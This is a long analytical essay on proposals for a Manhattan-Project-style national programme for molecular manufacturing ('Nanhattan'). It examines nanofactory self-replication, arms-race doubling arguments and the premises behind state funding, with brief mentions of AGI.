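# The "Nanhattan" analogy: proposals for a Manhattan-style national nanotechnology or AGI project

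## The Manhattan Project, molecular manufacturing and the word "Nanhattan"

The Manhattan Project analogy is the claim that a state should or will develop a new technology the way the United States developed the atomic bomb in the Second World War, through one urgent, well-funded programme. In the 1990s and 2000s, people who expected nanotechnology to let machines build almost anything atom by atom argued over whether their field needed such a programme. "Nanhattan Project", a pun on "nano" and "Manhattan", is a name for such a programme. People have since had the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

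In a 1997 paper archived by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud wrote that molecular nanotechnology and "advanced artificial general intelligence" might both arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He was discussing American military dominance and the powers that might challenge it.

### What the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army Corps of Engineers, with Britain and Canada as partners. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 money. An atomic bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody had a plant that could make either in quantity. The Army built the Clinton Engineer Works in Tennessee to enrich uranium and the Hanford Engineer Works in Washington State, where reactors produced plutonium.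 Over 80 percent of the budget went to building and running the production plants. The rest covered everything else, including the Los Alamos Laboratory in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

The money also came late. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, saying that a new kind of bomb might be possible. In February 1940 the Navy gave Columbia University only $6,000, most of which Szilard and Enrico Fermi spent on graphite. As late as July 1941 Lyman Briggs, who headed the government's uranium committee, was proposing to spend $167,000.

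A British calculation did much to change this. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, had estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Their answer was within an order of magnitude of 10 kilograms, which a bomber of the time could carry. The British sent their findings to Briggs, who locked them in a safe. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why no one there had reacted. Roosevelt approved a faster programme that October, two months before Pearl Harbor. In June 1942 he approved a plan with a budget of $90 million for the coming fiscal year.

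That plan was for a crash programme, which spends extra money to finish sooner, often by pursuing several technical routes at once. The scientists did not know which way of making bomb fuel would work, so their committee recommended developing five technologies at the same time, including competing methods of separating uranium isotopes and reactors for making plutonium. Colonel James Marshall, the Army's first head of the project, later admitted that he had never heard of fission at the time, but he knew that $90 million would not build four plants. A single TNT factory in Pennsylvania had just cost $128 million. The whole project eventually cost more than twenty times the $90 million.

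The duplication proved useful in 1944, when tests confirmed that plutonium from Hanford contained too much of the isotope plutonium-240 for the simple "gun" design, in which one piece of fuel is fired into another. The designers turned to implosion, a more complicated alternative they had kept as a low-priority fallback. They exploded an implosion bomb in the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945.

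Someone who calls for "a Manhattan Project" for another technology may have any of six features of this history in mind:

- a feared rival, since the officials who asked Roosevelt for the money cited the danger of a German atomic bomb;
- physics already understood, at least well enough for Frisch and Peierls to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need;
- one defined product, a bomb that an aircraft could carry;
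- money without normal limits, which rose from thousands of dollars to nearly two billion in about five years;
- secrecy, down to a cover name ("Development of Substitute Materials"), although Soviet spies got in anyway;
- a single command, under Major General Leslie Groves, who directed the project from 1942 to its end.

The real project only partly fit these descriptions. Its first priority rating for scarce materials was AA-3, the same as the TNT factory's, so for a while it had no special claim on wartime resources. The trouble with plutonium also shows that "physics already understood" is a matter of degree. In 1942 the physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible and roughly how much fuel it took, but not which of their bomb designs would work with which fuel.

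### Molecular manufacturing and the nanofactory

Ordinary nanotechnology is a very broad field. *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026), from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, describes it as the understanding and control of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The applications include electronics, textiles, sports equipment and medicine. Chris Phoenix, who was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that size was almost the only thing these had in common. He pointed out in *Nanoparticles, Nanobots, and Nanotechnology* that a wristwatch, a rock and a soap bubble may also be about the same size, but nobody would think of them as one subject.

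The people who wanted a Nanhattan Project had the much narrower goal of building products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer and for some years chairman of the Foresight Institute, brought the word "nanotechnology" into use in the mid-1980s for machines that did not yet exist. These machines, which he called molecular assemblers, would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. Once chemists and materials scientists were using "nanotechnology" for their own work, Drexler renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing". "Molecular nanotechnology" and "atomically precise manufacturing" are other names for much the same idea.

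The difference matters for the analogy because a government can spend heavily on nanotechnology without spending anything on molecular manufacturing. In an open letter to the US president, Drexler complained that American research was poorly focused on the molecular machines his goal required, and that short-term work in materials and microelectronics was drawing resources away. He did not object to that work, but he wanted molecular machine systems to become a central priority of the National Nanotechnology Initiative as well.

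In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, Drexler imagined swarms of microscopic assemblers working together. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* recounts that he later replaced the swarm with a single apparatus about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products of diamond and sapphire. This proposed desktop system for molecular manufacturing, called a nanofactory, could also make copies of itself. The design described in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* would run mainly on simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, with small amounts of a few other elements, and would need electricity and cooling.

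A nanofactory would work more like an assembly line than a printer. A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay on why the technology has not arrived, described the basic step. One tool holds the unfinished molecule still while another presses a feedstock molecule against it so that only one chemical bond can form. The station then passes the result along and repeats the step on the next piece. Other stations join these pieces into larger parts, most of them the kinds the factory itself is made of. On this account, the factory does not have to be perfectly reliable, as long as it finishes a copy of itself before too many of its production lines break down.

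Another participant, with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy (a technique for imaging and moving individual atoms), thought the approach had too many problems to work as Drexler envisaged it. He wrote that even in a vacuum where a gas molecule strikes any given point less than once a week, about 1 percent of a highly reactive surface will be dirty after a hundredth of a week. Atoms also come off the supply in clumps of unpredictable size, and a molecular ratchet meant to release them one at a time will sometimes slip backwards. He compared the task to getting a robot made of jelly to shuffle a deck of cards without sensors.

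The reply was that these are engineering problems. The chance of a ratchet slipping falls exponentially with the energy that drives it, roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the driving energy and kT the typical energy of thermal motion. At twenty times the thermal energy, the chance is about two in a billion. That is low enough for one ratchet taking one step, but a factory would take an enormous number of steps, and the reply doesn't address the dirt or the clumps. Neither the discussion thread nor more formal assessments have settled the matter. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995), a RAND study, called the viability of the technology in the foreseeable future a point of contention among both scientists and policy makers. Two decades later, the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving examined the field as a possible cause to fund. Its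 staff wrote in *Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that they were unsure how useful policy research could be without more agreement among experts on feasibility.

Of the six features, molecular manufacturing most obviously lacks physics that is already understood. Drexler disagreed, likening theoretical studies of molecular manufacturing to the calculations on nuclear chain reactions that physicists made before the Manhattan Project began. The comparison is partly fair, since in both cases people worked out on paper what a device might do before anyone could build it. But Frisch and Peierls were estimating one quantity for a reaction that experimenters had already produced in the laboratory, whereas nobody had produced an assembler.

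### The word and the comparison behind it

The coiner and first use of "Nanhattan" are unknown, but the comparison behind the pun had been made by 1992. That year Neil Jacobstein, later president of the technology company Teknowledge, called for "nothing less than a peacetime Manhattan Project" to achieve molecular manufacturing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the passage at length from a chapter on research sponsorship, which it lists as published in 1995.

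Jacobstein wanted an international collaboration of industry and government. Such a project would have no rival and would be hard to keep secret. He took from the wartime project the scale of its resources, its long and systematic effort, and its single goal. Five years later he was less sure that government involvement was necessary. In *R&D Targets and Regulatory Risks*, he described a commercial route in which specialised companies would combine the best available components into complete systems. He still welcomed huge government investment but thought this route might work without it.

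Others proposed a government programme without the wartime features of the Manhattan Project. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, lists peer review and the organisation of research among its subjects, both ordinary concerns of science policy.

On the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technologies met, the emphasis was almost the reverse of Jacobstein's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, joined a thread there about a federal nanotechnology programme, apparently in March 1999. In *U.S. Federal Nanotechnology Research Initiative?*, he sided with the United States. He argued that the faster someone developed nanotechnology and the longer it stayed secret, the smaller the chance of a "nanowar between equals". His main worry was that official recognition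 would bring other countries in and start an arms race. His argument borrows the rival and the secrecy from the Manhattan Project, but the two conflict, because a government programme large enough to be fast is also difficult to hide.

By 2004 there was still no national programme to design an assembler, which Freitas and Merkle found astonishing given the large payoff they expected. They wrote of repeated calls for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Apollo was public and broadcast on television, so the pairing suggests that people who made such calls usually had size and national commitment in mind rather than secrecy.

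Sometimes the comparison was about little more than money. In 2007 Russia put 130 billion roubles, then about $5.5 billion, into a state corporation for nanotechnologies. The Foresight Institute relayed a report in *The Economist* that people were comparing the corporation to the Manhattan Project. The corporation's remit covered nanotechnology in the broad sense, so it had no single product to develop, as the Manhattan Project had with the bomb.

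One can also accept that the United States has a rival but deny that the project needs large sums of money. A special report on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, discusses the belief that the first nation to develop nanotechnology would become the world's dominant power. It also says that the research was never "big science" and did not require anything like a Manhattan Project. If that were true, the analogy would fail, because a small country or a group without a state behind it could win the race, and being able to pay for a plant like Hanford would give the United States no advantage.

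*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the comparison to explain why nanotechnology has not been developed. Its author had once believed that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had credibly feared in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it, but he came to doubt this. He suggests that between about 1940 and 1969 the United States was unusually able to put its most capable people in charge of vast resources, and that it lost this ability once people stopped believing in an enemy that could conquer the country. On this view, a state cannot create a single competent command without the fear of a rival. He also concedes that nanotechnology would probably be easier than the Manhattan Project, unless someone demanded it in three years.

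The evidence for this large historical claim is thin, and much of it is the author's impressions of American politics and religion. Several readers were unconvinced, and one replied that Drexler had underestimated how much basic science remained to be done. If that reader is right, an enemy and a competent general would not have been enough. Groves could deal with uncertainty by spending more because he had several candidate processes for making the fuel and a rough figure for how much of it a bomb required, whereas the director of a Nanhattan Project in 2001 would first have had to find a process.

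## Why self-copying factories were expected to start an arms race

If a Nanhattan Project succeeded, its factory could make more factories. This is the main reason people thought a government might want to be first. A country that wants to make tanks faster has to build more tank factories, which takes years. A nanofactory might build another in days or hours. The case for a Nanhattan Project rests on the premise that the first state to own a nanofactory could outproduce every rival, including those with larger economies. This assumes that molecular manufacturing works at all. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Jacob (2024) thought the mathematics in Drexler's technical book held up well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds the book suggests. Jacob knew of only a handful of relevant experiments.

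### The doubling argument

One factory makes a copy of itself, then both make copies, and after n rounds there are 2^n factories. Ten rounds give about a thousand factories, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion. If each round takes a day, reaching a billion factories takes a month.

Now suppose that a rival starts a week later with an identical factory. If L is the delay and T is the time a doubling takes, the leader has 2^(L/T) times as much capacity as the rival. With L at seven days and T at one day this is 2^7, or 128. The rival has 1/128 of the leader's capacity, and the ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling. The result depends heavily on T:

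| Time per doubling | Time for thirty doublings | Leader's advantage over a rival one week behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 15 days | 16,384 to 1 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 128 to 1 |
| 1 week | 30 weeks | 2 to 1 |
| 30 days | about 2.5 years | 1.2 to 1 |

The size of a country's economy would matter little at first. A large country that began with ten factories instead of one would be only 3.3 doublings ahead. If the number of factories doubled every day, a small country could cancel that lead by starting a little over three days earlier. A government would therefore want a crash programme so that it could start sooner.

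But no country has unlimited carbon, energy or land, so neither side can keep doubling its factories forever. Suppose the leader runs out of something after thirty doublings, when it has about a billion factories and the rival has about 8.4 million. If the rival has equal resources, it will also reach a billion a week later. The leader would have to decide before then whether to use its advantage.

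### Gubrud's argument

Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, examined the military consequences in his 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He worried mostly about what would happen between countries with roughly equal technology.

He began with nuclear weapons, which he thought had produced a stalemate. When both sides can deliver hundreds of warheads, neither can expect a meaningful victory, because even one that gets past the defences would do unacceptable damage. Missile submarines are hard to find, so striking first does not remove the danger of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union could probably have built several times as many warheads, but they had no reason to.

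This nuclear stalemate took years to develop. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962. Throughout the 1950s, American forces stood ready to launch a massive pre-emptive strike if a major war looked inevitable. Gubrud thought the arrival of nanotechnology might resemble those years.

Gubrud described several ways in which nanotechnology could undermine nuclear deterrence. Self-copying machinery might dig deep shelters for a whole population within days and build small missile interceptors in almost any number. Devices as small as tiny insects might slip into a country and disable its weapons. But a nuclear power that felt threatened could build more warheads, and Gubrud found it easy to imagine nanotechnology raising the count into the millions. Deterrence would then last longer, but if it failed, the war would be much worse.

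Cold War strategists distinguished two kinds of stability. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead of a competitor gives a significant advantage. A crisis is unstable if there is a significant advantage in moving first, whether by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make both unstable.

His argument about the arms race applies the doubling argument to very short doubling times. He took fifteen minutes as a possible copying time, so a state that started an hour late would be four generations behind, a disadvantage of sixteen to one. Even an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The race would slow down only when each side began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Thirty doublings at this speed take seven and a half hours, so a government would have less than a working day to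 notice a rival's build-up and decide what to do, and would be tempted to start building before it was sure.

His argument about crises applies even to perfectly matched forces. Both sides would have weapons in the same oceans and near-Earth space, and as they added more, opposing weapons would be closer together and could be hit sooner. If one side attacked everywhere at once, the other's alarm could travel no faster than light, and in practice would be slower, so it would lose many weapons before they could fire back. Cheap sensors spread through the sea would also expose submarines. The build-up would therefore give each side a growing reason to strike first.

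Of the two arguments, only the one about a race to build depends on very fast copying. The fifteen-minute figure comes from what Gubrud called a typical conceptual picture of the technology. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, specialised feedstocks and more energy. The incentive to strike first would exist even if the weapons had taken years to build, provided that enough of them were close together.

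Gubrud also doubted that a single state would get far ahead. He thought the cost of developing molecular manufacturing would rise steeply the earlier a country wanted it, so the United States would have to pay a great deal for a lead of a few years. By the same reasoning, countries that could not afford a "Manhattan Project" might not be far behind. The leading country would have a few years at most to stop rivals from emerging, and Gubrud doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear power to do it.

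Gubrud still expected an arms race, because rivals would have to guard against a decisive lead even if nobody was likely to get one. His paper is therefore awkward support for a Nanhattan Project, since it gives a state reason to fear being second but little reason to expect much gain from being first. He wanted arms control with intrusive inspections, a treaty against weapons in orbit and eventually an integrated international security system.

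He thought artificial general intelligence could lead to the same trouble even if assemblers proved unworkable. He defined it as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. In his view, people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being pushed into wars. A fully automated system of production could in principle copy itself without nanotechnology, though probably much more slowly. He thought the worst case might be both technologies arriving at once, since AI could design nanosystems and assemblers could build more powerful computers.

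Gubrud's article contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalled that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested it as the title of a book. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only a few years later. At least two people seem to have arrived at the phrase separately, so there may be an even earlier use.

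### A secret lead in CRN's scenario

In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), where Phoenix worked, published eight fictional scenarios about how molecular manufacturing might arrive. The first, which appeared in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), describes what amounts to a Nanhattan Project, though it doesn't use the name. CRN said it meant the scenarios to start discussions, not as predictions.

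In the story, terrorists attack four American cities in 2014 with a flu-like pathogen, using hundreds of small drones made on 3D printers. The president asks a panel what manufacturing technology might come next, and then orders a secret programme called PROJECT ROOM@BOTTOM. The programme has a working molecular manufacturing facility by February 2017. The researchers say they could build several generations of machines in the following year, but their managers are cautious, and production begins only in April 2018. The first military devices take about six weeks from design proposal to deployment.

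The president then decides to keep the technology secret even if this means using it less. The government spreads millions of tiny surveillance devices through the United States, many disguised as the radio tags on consumer goods. China's own secret programme, which began in 2012 and which the CIA has not detected, succeeds in early 2020. That August, China invades and disarms North Korea in the "Six-Minute War", using thousands of small drones to destroy missiles at their base. A few months later, hackers in Texas discover the American surveillance devices, and the public learns that its government had the technology for years and did little with it.

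The American lead in this story is about three years, or more than a thousand doublings at one a day. That is far more than the Earth's resources would allow, yet China is the country that gains from the technology. CRN's group made the story up, so it is not evidence of how governments would behave. But it points to a gap in the doubling argument, which assumes that the leader will produce as much as it can, because a state that wants to hide its factories can't have a billion of them. Yudkowsky had hoped that a long period of secrecy would prevent a war between equals, but in this scenario the leader wastes its head start by staying secret and can't see its rival catching up, because the rival is hiding its work too.

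### How fast could a nanofactory copy itself?

Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, gave the fullest answer from the people who expected rapid growth. He assumed someone had already built a working fabricator, a programmable device about 200 nanometres across that makes a block of its own size from dissolved feedstock. He then worked out how to combine enormous numbers of these fabricators in a factory. Small cranes join eight blocks into one twice as wide, larger cranes join eight of those, and after nineteen such steps the factory has a solid product about 10.5 centimetres across.

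The factory would measure roughly 1 by 1 by 0.5 metres. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* puts its weight at 9.4 kilograms without coolant and its output at about 4 kilograms of product every three hours. At that rate, it would take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours, to make a duplicate. An overview earlier in the paper gives fifteen hours, and Freitas and Merkle's summary of the paper gives twelve.

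All of these numbers depend on the three-hour cycle. Phoenix based it on an assembler design by Merkle that would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle thought a different control system could make it run ten times faster. Phoenix called the estimate "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had a detailed design for the fabricator. He also calculated that growing the first full-sized factory from a single assembler would take at least forty days, even if every design worked the first time.

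Mike Treder was less guarded in CRN's publicity, writing in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that the factory could rapidly make more nanofactories "while using minimal resources". The design requires about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, and each factory would draw about 200 kilowatts while running. Nearly all of this would turn into heat, which a coolant containing tiny capsules of ice would have to carry away.

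In September 2004 a blogger writing as selenite0, whom Phoenix called Karl, wrote that the basic design could be made to work but needed so much supporting equipment that it would not copy itself quickly. Phoenix replied that the factory would draw power from solar collectors, not a wall socket, and would have "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he had not calculated. The critic answered that a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooling, so the copying time should include the time needed to make them. He expected the factory itself to account for only a small part of the total time.

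Phoenix's own figures support him on this point. Twelve doublings, which take six days at twelve hours each, make 4,096 factories. Together they would draw about 820 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. The next doubling needs a second power station, and the one after that needs two more. A billion factories would draw 200 terawatts. Phoenix estimated that a square mile of desert receives an average of more than 500 megawatts of sunlight and that his collectors could convert about half of it. A billion factories would therefore need up to 800,000 square miles of collectors, slightly more than the area of Mexico.

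The collectors also take time to make. Phoenix thought that a collector would recover the energy spent on making it in "only a few days". If this takes three days, making the collectors for one new factory, which must supply 200 kilowatts, uses as much energy as an existing factory draws in three days. The existing factory would therefore need three days to make the collectors and half a day to make the copy, so the doubling time rises from twelve hours to three and a half days. Thirty doublings then take fifteen weeks instead of fifteen days, and a rival one week behind has a quarter of the leader's capacity instead of 1/16,384. This estimate leaves out the cooling plant and any way of storing power for the night. Either country could grow faster for the first few days if it had spare power stations.

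Feedstock looks like less of a problem, at least in bulk. A billion factories would contain about 9.4 million tonnes of material, mostly carbon, and Gubrud thought most nations had enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Purity might be harder, since selenite0 listed contaminated feedstock among the likely causes of breakdowns, along with stray reactive molecules and fragments of broken products. Phoenix considered routine mechanical failures either extremely unlikely or fixable by debugging, and expected simulations to predict the fabricator's mechanical behaviour within known limits. The critic replied that simulations can't reveal problems nobody has thought of, which are usually the worst ones in a new technology.

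Some of the critic's other objections matter less. He calculated that moving blocks through the factory would take 23 minutes rather than the few seconds Phoenix had allowed, but this adds little to a three-hour cycle. He also argued that the larger cranes would need protection from vibration. That would add equipment to copy, but it does not seem to be a fundamental obstacle.

The most important disagreement was about whether the factory could make everything it needs. Phoenix claimed that automating the last 1 percent of the process would cut the cost of each manufactured feature at least a thousandfold. If 1 percent of each factory's mass had to come from ordinary industry, the first thousand factories would need only 94 kilograms of outside parts, but a billion would need 94,000 tonnes, and the whole process could then grow no faster than the suppliers of those parts. The critic called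 the first self-copying factory "an existence proof, not a transformative device", as he expected it to be slow and its products to be unable to compete with those of specialised factories.

The critique makes a build-up within hours look very unlikely for an early nanofactory. It weakens Phoenix's broader worry, that governments would be unprepared, much less. He told his critic that even a year was not enough time to make policy. If support equipment stretched each doubling to a month, one factory could still become a billion in two and a half years. But at that speed a rival that started a week later would be only slightly behind, and the leader would need a head start of several months to have a large advantage.

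J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Nanofuture*, doubted that a desktop machine would start the process. In Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, he argued that billion-dollar plants could make tabletop nanofactories long before tabletop nanofactories could make each other. A more expensive factory would always outproduce a cheaper one, because it could divide the work among specialised machines. If Hall was right, a country's existing wealth would matter more than the doubling argument implies, and a small country could not overcome a large one just by starting three days earlier.

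Yet Hall also thought that growth could eventually be faster than exponential. Two factories could build one larger, more specialised factory instead of two more copies, and each generation would then take less time than the last. If the first generation takes a day and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... days, which never exceeds two days however many generations there are. Hall knew that resources and the speed of light would eventually stop this, but he thought the most important constraint was having a design for each new generation.

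A shortage of designs would also limit what the first owner could do with the factory. Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compared that owner to someone in 1946 who had an IBM Blue Gene, a modern supercomputer, but no software for it. The post predicted that AI would help write the design software. If designs are the bottleneck, the leader's advantage lies partly in files, which are easy to steal. Phoenix estimated that the complete specification of his nanofactory would take up 10 gigabytes to a terabyte. A spy could carry that out on a single disk, although the rival would still need a working fabricator to use it.

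## The case for a state nanotechnology programme, premise by premise

The fear of a rival with a head start explains why a government might want the first nanofactory. It does not show that the government should pay to develop one, because the same fear could justify a treaty, a ban or a close watch on foreign laboratories. To get from the fear to a Nanhattan Project, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

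1. Someone will build molecular manufacturing.
2. An early start is safer than a late one.
3. One programme can be made safer than many.
4. A state or an international body is the right owner.
5. Therefore a government should fund a concentrated programme now.

The later premises depend on the earlier ones. If nobody was going to build the technology anyway, the safest choice would be not to start a programme. If several programmes are as safe as one, a government has no safety reason to concentrate the work. Drexler and Phoenix provided much of the support for the individual premises, but Drexler put his hopes in private investment, and Phoenix, who had once thought a state programme safer, later changed his mind.

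### Someone will build it

The FAS Public Interest Report's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quoted Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that people would develop the technology within three decades. He thought it might take only ten years, because it would be so useful and was getting easier to develop. Zyvex Labs, a company in the field, called its arrival within twenty years "almost certain" and described people racing to be first, but Zyvex had a product to develop and was not a neutral forecaster. Smith reported in 1998 that proponents claimed to need no new scientific breakthroughs, only more skill in handling individual molecules and better computing and communications. Smith hoped they were right but did not have "faith" that they were, and he thought the political and financial barriers might be insurmountable.

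Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, gave the optimism a technical basis. He had presented an earlier version to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to examine the subject. He divided the work into three milestones:

- basic molecular manufacturing, which places molecules precisely under digital control;
- exponential molecular manufacturing, which uses such systems to build more of them;
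- integrated molecular manufacturing, which joins the output into large products, as a nanofactory would.

He thought researchers had almost reached the basic stage. Liao and Seeman had built a machine out of DNA that could assemble other DNA strands in a sequence they chose. Oyabu and colleagues had removed and replaced single silicon atoms using only mechanical force, though they had not reported building a pattern of several atoms.

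Getting from there to exponential manufacturing requires very small tools. A scanning probe microscope might weigh two kilograms and place ten carbon atoms a second. Two kilograms of carbon contain about 10^26 atoms, so the microscope would need about 10^25 seconds, or 300 million billion years, to make its own weight in product. If the tool is shrunk by a factor of s in every dimension, its mass falls by a factor of s^3 and it works about s times faster, so the time it needs to make its own weight falls by a factor of s^4. A tool a million times smaller, about 100 nanometres across, would need about ten seconds. Phoenix wrote 100 seconds, apparently because of a slip in the first step, but the difference doesn't affect his argument, since he thought even 10,000 seconds, about the time an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink, would be good enough.

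The calculation shows what a tiny tool could do if it worked. It would have to perform ten million operations a second, about ten times as many as the fastest known enzymes. Phoenix described at least four basic processes by which such tools might build things:

| Process | How it would work | Where it stood in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymers | A machine links molecules into a chain, which folds into a working part, as proteins do | Phoenix thought a self-copying version was a fairly small step from existing systems |
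| Solids built in liquid with strong bonds | A machine adds small molecular blocks, which bond permanently as they arrive | Little studied |
| Solids built in liquid with weaker bonds | Weaker attractions hold the blocks in place, and a later step may lock them together | Little studied |
| Solids built in a vacuum | Machines hold every reactive molecule and build materials such as diamond | Researchers had moved single atoms but had no complete, tested set of reactions for arbitrary shapes |

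Treder's press release for the paper (2005, in *Molecular Manufacturing*) quoted Phoenix as saying that the goal looked intimidating as a single challenge but that people could achieve it step by step. A step-by-step path makes it more believable that someone will build the technology, and makes a crash programme less necessary, because a company might pay for an early stage to sell sensors or research tools.

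Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he recalled that conversations with physicists had once convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody built one in that time.

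The unsettled dispute over feasibility is a more direct problem for the premise. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drew on conversations with five people who knew the field and on two official reviews. The National Academy's 2006 review identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that "soft" machines made of biological molecules could build "hard" diamond ones, though he could not rule it out. His doubt matters for Phoenix's list, because the polymer process was the closest to working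 but the diamond process promised the best materials.

In his open letter to the president, Drexler wrote that policy makers did not have to defer to narrow technical experts here. He argued that all manufacturing needs machines with moving parts, so advanced nanotechnology would need them too. The critics could accept this, but they doubted whether machines so small could place reactive molecules reliably, or with more than a few materials. A policy maker can't settle those questions by thinking about factories in general.

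The premise is also in some tension with what its supporters said about money. In *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes compiled by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Phoenix put worldwide spending on the technology at about $1 million a year, assuming there was no secret project. That is very little for something people were supposedly racing to build. Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that many researchers had avoided the field because its reputation for speculation, dogmatism and alarm could have damaged their careers. Drexler thought disagreement about feasibility was holding up progress, whereas Jones thought the science was very hard. If Drexler was right, one convincing demonstration could bring in the money and start the race late, but more money would achieve much less if Jones was right.

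In a fictional scenario in Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, the premise fails in another way. Each partial success is useful by itself, so researchers and investors lose interest in the original goal. The real field has not advanced far enough to test this. The US Department of Energy says one of its projects has the ambitious goal of building three-dimensional structures by mechanically guided chemistry "for the first time".

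The claim that someone will eventually develop molecular manufacturing is hard to refute. But a case for spending money now needs a date, and most of the dates given in the early 2000s were wrong or have yet to arrive.

### An early start is safer than a late one

Three months after the attacks of 11 September, Drexler sent the Foresight Institute's members an appeal for donations, *Nanotechnology* (2001), in which he argued that waiting was dangerous. As laboratories and tools improved around the world, he argued, a project to develop molecular manufacturing would need less money and fewer people each year and become easier to hide. He concluded, "Let's do it fast, while it's more difficult, expensive, and harder to conceal."

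If the cheapest possible project costs $1 billion today and better tools halve the price every five years, it will cost $250 million after ten years, which only governments and large companies could afford. After fifty years it will cost about $1 million, and a terrorist group could afford it. On this view, a responsible developer should go first while few others can, and use the time to prepare defences.

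Joy's essay gives some support to the worry about hidden projects. He pointed out that the last step in proving a technology need not be as large and hard as it was for the atomic bomb, and that the breakthrough to self-copying machines might come suddenly. If so, outsiders might see nothing comparable to Hanford beforehand.

But a project can be expensive and still secret. Phoenix told GiveWell that a government could develop several component technologies at once and have designs ready by the time the machines were. The programme would need physicists and chemists, he said, but not necessarily famous ones, so observers might not notice that they had stopped publishing. He thought it could take as few as ten years, possibly with no warning. An early start therefore reduces the danger from small hidden groups but does little about secret state programmes, and a state is much better placed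 to use a nanofactory to build an arsenal.

The five people who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret "Manhattan Project". Open Philanthropy found disagreement about how plausible such a project was.

Another problem with Drexler's letter is that a faster programme could deliver the technology before the safeguards are ready. He wrote that it would take "years, even decades" to work out ways of preventing abuse and turn them into official policy. Suppose that takes twenty years. If a fast programme succeeds in ten, the world has the technology for a decade without safeguards, whereas if nobody hurries and the technology takes thirty, the safeguards are ready a decade early. Drexler wanted to start on both at once, which helps, but he was still asking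 for faster technology, and his only way to speed up the policy was more donations. The best reason I can think of for accepting his argument despite this gap is the plausible claim that people only take safeguards seriously once a technology looks close.

The years since 2001 are a weak test of the claim that waiting makes a project easier. In 2003 Phoenix thought the technology might be ten years away, and in 2014 he still thought a determined government would need about ten. The two estimates are for slightly different things, but the second should have been shorter if waiting had made a project much easier. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later retrospective, leaves open whether the delay was good or bad.

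### One programme can be made safer than many

In 2003 Phoenix and Treder proposed a nanofactory that a central authority would administer and restrict. The public could use such factories widely, but only to make products the authority allowed. Drexler later suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excluded weapons. A household might then own a machine that could make furniture and solar cells but not guns.

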